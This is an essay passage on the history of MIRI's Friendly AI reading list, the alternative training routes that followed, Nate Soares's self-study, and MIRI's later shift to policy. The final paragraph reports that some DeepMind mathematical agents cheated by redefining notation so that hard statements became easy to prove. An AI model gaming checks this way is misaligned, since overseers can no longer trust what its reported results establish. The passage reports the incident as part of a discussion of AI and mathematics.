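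A commenter also suggested studying relevant subjects that were not on the list, to have different tools from other Friendly AI researchers. In a field without an accepted method, the problem with any recommended curriculum is that if everyone learns the same 22 subjects, nobody will find an answer that depends on another one.

Richard Loosemore rejected the whole approach, writing that the advice to study mathematics and theoretical computer science was "useless for understanding the Friendliness Problem". He argued that an AI controlled by an explicit top-level goal would need a goal abstract enough to guide a general intelligence, and he knew of no control method that stays stable with such goals. He therefore expected designers to give an AI a very large number of weak constraints, each of which affects its behaviour only slightly. He thought such a system might be friendly and stable,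 but that its friendliness would probably remain unprovable forever, because nobody can derive the overall behaviour of a complex system from its parts.

Loosemore's conclusion is too strong. A stable method may exist even though nobody knew one in 2013, and mathematics can be useful without proving everything about a system. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas even though they can't follow every molecule in it. His picture of the AI itself has proved more accurate. The behaviour of today's language models comes from billions of numerical weights adjusted during training, and engineers mostly learn how a model behaves by testing it.

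### Learning by experiment

The strongest argument against a long reading list is that students can now do such tests themselves. One exercise is to build a steering vector. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. The student gives the model a few dozen cheerful texts and a few dozen sad ones, records the numbers at a middle layer, and subtracts the average for the sad texts from the average for the cheerful ones. The difference is the steering vector. While the model writes, the student adds this vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the numbers at that layer, and has a second model rate how happy the output sounds. If the ratings don't rise, either the idea or the code was wrong.

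This takes an afternoon and uses linear algebra, statistics and programming. Students quickly find out what they have misunderstood, and can then read to fill gaps they have run into. Even years of courses don't teach some research skills, such as choosing a promising question or noticing that a favourite explanation is false. Nesov conceded this about his own reading list in 2010. Someone who starts research after a month learns early whether they are any good at it, while a student following Helm's list might not find out for four years.

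*Leveling Up* (Orpheus16, 2023) collects advice for people with up to about two years' experience in alignment research. It includes *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, a September 2022 essay by Orpheus16 and Thomas Larsen that links to Helm's list. Orpheus16 and Larsen advised beginners to learn linear algebra, multivariable differential calculus, probability and basic machine learning very well, and to learn anything else when their work required it. But they also warned that some people never find time for the relevant mathematics.

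ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches this way in London. It scheduled its ninth course for 5 October to 6 November 2026, keeping the four- or five-week format it used in autumn 2025. An optional first week covers neural networks. In the following weeks, students build and examine a transformer (the kind of network behind language models), study reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), and write tests of what models can and will do. They spend the last week on a research project. On most early days, students program in pairs. Applicants should code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and preparation takes about eight hours.

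The eighth course drew 571 applications, and 26 people finished it in June 2026. ARENA found that their average rating of their own skill, on a ten-point scale, rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models. These are self-assessments without a comparison group. Six participants had full-time safety jobs lined up, all from offers made before the course began. The participants thought learning the same material alone would have taken about 9.6 weeks, and one of them valued the structure and motivation more than the speed.

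BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* requires even less time, 30 hours over six days or six weeks. It is free, and a two-hour introductory course provides enough background. Students spend much of the time reading, writing and discussing in small groups online, so it is closer to a survey of the field than to laboratory training. According to the outline in BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI*, they spend two hours on interpretability in practice and one on how a company of their choice tests for safety, and finish by writing a one-page plan. Graduates can go on to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, where they produce their own piece of work, which may be a blog post if they can't code.

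### The continuing case for breadth

John Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) recommends far more subjects than the MIRI list. Wentworth, who does theoretical research on agents, wrote it for students who want to work on problems that nobody yet understands. He argued that if a field's usual tools were enough, someone would already have solved its problems, so a researcher needs tools from many other fields. He preferred breadth to depth because he thought students benefit most from their first exposure to a subject, after which they at least know what to look up. He also suggested keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying every new tool on one of them.

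Wentworth's choices support several of the complaints from 2013. He included economics, biology and game theory, with a textbook that covers bargaining and mechanism design, and when a reader proposed cryptography, he agreed that it made sense. He thought parallel programming helps little with alignment, but he kept numerical algorithms because he thought some of their key ideas apply to modelling the world in general. He was less enthusiastic about pure mathematics than Helm. He advised students to skip introductory courses in analysis, topology and abstract algebra, and thought that in logic the concepts mattered more than full rigour. He also wanted theorists to build machine learning systems largely from scratch.

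Wentworth took five or six years, beginning in high school, to cover most of the subjects on his list. A commenter objected that nobody could get through it all in a reasonable time and that finding a mentor would do more good. Wentworth had already written that "you absolutely do not need to study all of this", since each subject adds something and the benefit doesn't depend on finishing the list. In Helm's sequence, by contrast, a student who stops before the last four subjects misses the logic needed for the problem of self-trust.

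In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argued that short training also affects which problems people choose. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries to make an AI reveal what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with, sees after a few months that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a weaker judge, and produces small but visible results, so funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter. Wentworth thought that progress on the hard problems took roughly the skill of a physicist with a doctorate. He had tried training people himself and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

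He assumed that most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems, and did not try to convince anyone who disagreed. One reviewer replied that much of what he criticised was sensible, because people should prefer problems they can make progress on, and said he was wrong about trainees' technical background. Another reader argued that easy problems sometimes lead to the hard ones, pointing to older language researchers who had insisted that neural networks captured only the surface of language and then watched those networks overtake their own methods.

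Nobody has compared similar students who took each route, so the choice between them rests on arguments like these. The routes also overlap more than they seem to. Twelve of the 26 people who finished the June course at ARENA held doctorates or were working towards them, so many participants took the five-week course after years of study. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course that Yevgeny Liokumovich has been teaching in Toronto since September 2026, combines the two routes. It begins with the growth of AI capabilities, the theory of deep learning and the training of language models, and later covers game theory, formal verification and decision theory. The course has no formal prerequisites, and Liokumovich grades students on a research project that should contribute something new.

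## What came of studying the list, and how it was replaced

Nate Soares is the best-documented case of someone who studied from the 2013 list and went on to do Friendliness research. In the summer of 2013 he was a programmer at Google in Seattle who had just started donating to MIRI and learning mathematics. He posted reviews of the books to LessWrong as he finished them, and later tallied the effort in *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, a post on his blog Minding Our Way.

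He studied from 11 August to 12 December 2013, for just under 500 hours by his own estimate. He put in 30 to 40 hours in a normal week on top of his job, but only 5 to 15 in November, when he also took part in a novel-writing challenge. These weekly figures add up to between 420 and 600 hours, so his estimate is plausible. He finished five textbooks: *Heuristics and Biases*, *Cognitive Science*, *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*, *Naive Set Theory* and *Computability and Logic*. He also read half of *Model Theory* and half of *The Logic of Provability*.

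He read, did the exercises and wrote down the hard parts in his own words. When he couldn't solve an exercise, he put it aside, later tried restating it, and if that failed, asked on a mathematics website. He thought that writing summaries, especially of MIRI's research papers, kept him from glossing over things. He still saw his friends, but his performance at work fell from "exemplary" to "good", he lost a little weight, and he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep.

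MIRI invited Soares to the first two days of its December workshop and let him stay longer if things went well. They did, and he helped Benja Fallenstein discover "Fallenstein's Monster", a result about tiling agents. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) summarised what they had proved by the following May: certain agents that act on proofs can approve successors like themselves without running into the obstacle from Löb's theorem, if they can prove some basic favourable properties of their environment. MIRI made him a research associate within weeks of the workshop. He became a full-time researcher on 1 April 2014 and executive director on 1 June 2015. About a year after the workshop he counted twelve papers, nine with himself as the main author.

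### What one case can show

Soares warned that he was a single data point, and his background was unusual. He had a degree in computer science, had taught himself Haskell and had read some category theory, so he already knew a good part of Helm's 22 subjects. He spent most of his 500 hours on the logic he lacked. At his pace of roughly 80 hours a book, 22 textbooks would take about 1,800 hours, or a year of 35-hour weeks, and the graduate texts would probably take more than 80 hours each.

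Soares also departed from the list. He studied category theory third, though Helm had put it last, and used it with set theory as a warm-up for model theory. Muehlhauser pointed him to texts on provability, and he collected further suggestions from people close to the research. Looking back, he judged the first two books, which covered the two subjects Helm wanted everyone to begin with, "not particularly relevant" to MIRI's research at the time, although *Heuristics and Biases* had been useful to him personally. For others with his background, he recommended only *Naive Set Theory*, *Computability and Logic* and the first two chapters of *Model Theory*.

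In October 2013, while Soares was still studying, a LessWrong reader asked him why he thought the list would get him to his goal. The reader thought it could give a beginner some initial directions but was otherwise too "sparse/arbitrary" to help without significant changes, and Soares's reviews showed that he was no beginner. Soares answered that the list was presumably somewhat relevant, since MIRI ran the research and maintained the list, but that he didn't regard it as sacred. Several people had already told him that it lacked the books that mattered most for MIRI's current work.

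The reader seems to have been right, since Soares succeeded with a heavily edited version of the list and advice from the people who would later judge his work. His case shows that a strong programmer could reach the research frontier of a very young field in four months of evenings and weekends, but not how many of those who tried would have managed it.

### Other readers

Some readers followed his example. Another *Book Review* covered Rosen's discrete mathematics textbook. Its reviewer had been working through MIRI's recommended books for months and planned to review two more. When someone offered to join in, the reviewer warned that MIRI's selection did not suit beginners, because most of the books assume a decent mathematical background. Two other readers, both about a quarter of the way through Rosen, agreed to keep each other to a schedule by private message. *Math Upskilling Notes*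 (Udell, 2022) covers three textbooks, on set theory, linear algebra and probability. Udell drew on MIRI's old guide and Wentworth's study plan, and named Soares among his inspirations.

Alex Turner, who later wrote his doctoral dissertation on AI alignment, reviewed a linear algebra textbook on his blog, TurnTrout, after Soares had reviewed an earlier edition. He reported that he needed fewer hints over time even as the problems got harder. But in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he counted "catching up" among his mistakes. He had studied subjects such as analysis and topology partly out of curiosity and partly because he felt he owed a debt until he knew as much as Yudkowsky and other researchers. A clear set of prerequisites always gave him something to work on, and without one he would have felt adrift. He didn't blame MIRI's list for this, and he was still proud of how much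 mathematics he had learned. Still, his account describes a danger of any long list, that a student can feel productive for years while putting off the harder question of what to work on.

Nobody appears to have counted the people who started the list and gave up. Those who wrote reviews were probably more persistent than most.

### The 2014 guide

In 2014, after Helm had left MIRI, a reader asked whether its course page was still up to date. Soares replied that it wasn't and that he had little time to fix it. By 6 November he had turned the page into *A Guide to MIRI's Research*.

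| Area | 2013 list | 2014 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and computability | Books by Mendelson, Sipser and Cutland | *Computability and Logic* in place of all three |
| Probability | *Probability and Computing* and a book by Feller | Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and a book on graphical models |
| Programming and computation | Functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum and parallel computing | Dropped |
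| Machine learning | A course and textbook | Dropped, later restored |
| Decision theory and game theory | Named in the last line | Textbooks on both |
| MIRI's own research | A general pointer to more than 30 papers | Papers on each topic, in reading order |

When a reader asked why so much computer science had gone, Soares explained that he had applied a narrower test. He thought Helm had chosen subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant to Friendly AI, before MIRI began examining the technical questions. Soares included only what people needed to understand the research MIRI was then doing. He kept model theory but reduced it, because he considered the old textbook "rather brutal" and thought an introduction to logic would cover what readers needed. MIRI moved *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, *Good and Real* and some of the psychology to the introduction of a new electronic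 edition of Yudkowsky's essays.

The reading order for the papers was the most useful addition. Helm had given students 22 subjects and left them to find the open problems themselves. Soares explained each problem briefly and then listed what to read about it.

One of these problems is logical uncertainty. In one example, someone drops a ball into a box containing an elaborate machine, and the ball comes out of one of two chutes. An observer who doesn't know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability theory. A second observer has the complete plans of the machine but no time to work out where the ball will go. Probability theory doesn't describe this observer's uncertainty well, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. An AI that reasons about a complicated program, or about another AI, is in the same position as the second observer.

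Another problem arises when an AI's goal is defined in terms of a theory of the world that the AI later replaces. Suppose an AI values only diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and starts with a theory in which atoms are the basic objects. It then learns that atoms consist of smaller particles, and nothing in its new theory is labeled "carbon". Unless it can work out that its designers meant atoms with six protons, it may start searching for some hidden true carbon.

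Soares told readers to learn the basics, then choose one topic and study it in depth, but "please do not grind away for the sake of grinding away". They could skip what they already knew and drop a textbook they disliked. To join MIRI, they could attend a workshop, as he had, or solve an open problem and post the answer on a research forum. This was a better test than Helm's, since solving a problem is better evidence that someone can do research than finishing a syllabus. Still, one reader wanted the old page back for its passage about gifted students who don't feel unusual among their classmates, hoping to show it to a friend who was afraid of not being clever enough.

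### The missing AI textbook

The first version of the guide contained no textbook on AI. A programmer who was trying to build a general AI in his spare time objected strongly, and called MIRI's work irrelevant to him. One of his arguments came from the theory of search. If a path has k steps with b choices at each, a search from the start examines about b^k paths, while two searches that begin at opposite ends and meet in the middle examine about 2b^(k/2). With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 paths instead of a million. He wanted researchers to start from AI designs that people could build, as well as from theory, and let each search guide the other.

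Soares replied that nobody had located the other end. MIRI could not yet formally define friendly behaviour, so it was not yet searching for a design. He compared this stage with Shannon's work on chess in 1950. Shannon described a method that would play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, and he didn't need to know the game-playing shortcuts of his day. Building a program that beat Garry Kasparov took about another half a century and a great deal of practical knowledge. Soares expected Friendly AI to need such knowledge later too.

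The search argument fails if nobody can recognise the goal. But another reader made a better version of it, pointing out that Shannon at least knew the rules of chess. If practical work showed that utility theory was the wrong way to describe decisions, researchers who had ignored that work could spend years formalising Friendliness in a framework that would never produce a useful result. Soares granted that other approaches would make more use of existing AI, but said that MIRI, with three full-time researchers, couldn't try them all. MIRI then put a standard AI textbook back near the bottom of the guide. In 2016 it added a research agenda on machine learning, and the guide began recommending courses in the subject again.

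### Later courses and advice

In 2018 a group called RAISE began to turn this kind of reading into free online lessons. Its *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* covered mostly set theory, computability and logic, and sent students to textbook chapters with exercises. The first level had 45 pages of reading and could take a newcomer ten hours. After four months of adding lessons, RAISE paused to make them easier to use. It split up the first level and put problems and solutions into the lessons, since many textbooks give no solutions. A reader doubted that this was the best use of RAISE's effort, because good set theory textbooks already existed and material on recent machine learning was harder to find in one place. RAISE planned to add machine learning and was already building a separate course on current alignment research.

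MIRI was moving away from its guide by then. In March 2019 it noted that it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015. It now encouraged people with a background in computer science or software engineering to apply for a workshop or an engineering job, and told them that they didn't need to know its research beforehand. For those who preferred theory, it suggested exercises on fixed points by Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher. A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. The sentence S in the proof of Löb's theorem is similar in that it is equivalent to a statement about S. Garrabrant advised taking the introductory class in every branch of mathematics and learning enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. He had found later classes much less helpful.

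Garrabrant also gave the frankest account of the reading list, when someone asked on LessWrong whether it covered MIRI's newer work, including his theory of finite factored sets. MIRI's *June 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced that theory as one of its largest results, so he probably answered in mid-2021 or later. He had joined MIRI in 2015 and wrote that he had read almost none of the books. He summarized the reasoning behind the list as the belief that anyone who wants to understand minds from the ground up should learn mathematics, and that people in a field without an agreed method need breadth and foundations.

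He advised anyone who planned to study the mathematics for two years and then ask MIRI for a job to talk to somebody there first. He thought the books suited people who would want to understand the mathematics even if MIRI switched to fighting global poverty. For her own research programme, Vanessa Kosoy recommended functional analysis and algorithmic information theory, neither of which Helm had listed. By this time, alignment theorists were working on such varied mathematics that one syllabus could no longer prepare people for all of it.

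### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI did switch, though not to global poverty. In 2017 it moved its main effort to new, engineering-heavy research, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, because it had lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time and had become relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI. Malo Bourgon, to whom Helm had once directed qualified readers, was by then its chief executive. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

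Soares and Yudkowsky went further and believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They thought it should first make people smarter, for example by running human minds on computers. On that view, no reading list is enough to prepare people for the work. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented when MIRI announced its new strategy. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term, and wanted that research to draw on agent foundations, among other things, to support regulation.

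At the end of June 2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant. MIRI praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected such research to produce significant results soon enough. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the process leading to the decision, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. A reader of MIRI's June newsletter found the decision hard to reconcile with the new strategy, asking why MIRI would stop supporting people who were working on alignment if it wanted a pause to give people time to solve it. The objection has force, because MIRI's stated reason was lack of time, and a pause would provide more.

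MIRI still funds a small amount of technical research, but its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (mid-2026) reported mainly on media appearances, articles and six papers by its governance team. During MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025, an employee who was asked which past projects had succeeded defended the earlier mathematical work, calling the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee was giving a personal opinion to potential donors.

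People with less reason to defend the work disagree about it. In the discussion under *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, one commenter doubted that intelligence could have a theory as clean as those in physics, and expected close study of human intelligence to be more relevant. The author replied that physics and biology must also have looked hopelessly messy before Newton and Darwin. That may be true, but Newton and Darwin, like von Neumann and Shannon, are examples chosen with hindsight. MIRI's researchers had used another commenter's result on cooperation through Löb's theorem. He saw little connection between agent foundations and the AIs that companies are now developing, but he still loved the work, which he called "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

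The assumption that a shortage of mathematicians limits progress has weakened too. In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems that people had long failed to prove, and the proof checker Lean verified many of the proofs. If someone could state a problem in Friendly AI exactly, they might no longer need a team of gifted graduates to solve it. They would still need people to turn the philosophical question into the right mathematical one, because a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it is given. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, described an experiment in which some of Google DeepMind's mathematical agents cheated with "local notation hacks", which can change what a symbol means so that a hard statement looks the same but becomes easy to prove. Other agents noticed the trick and reported it to the organisers.
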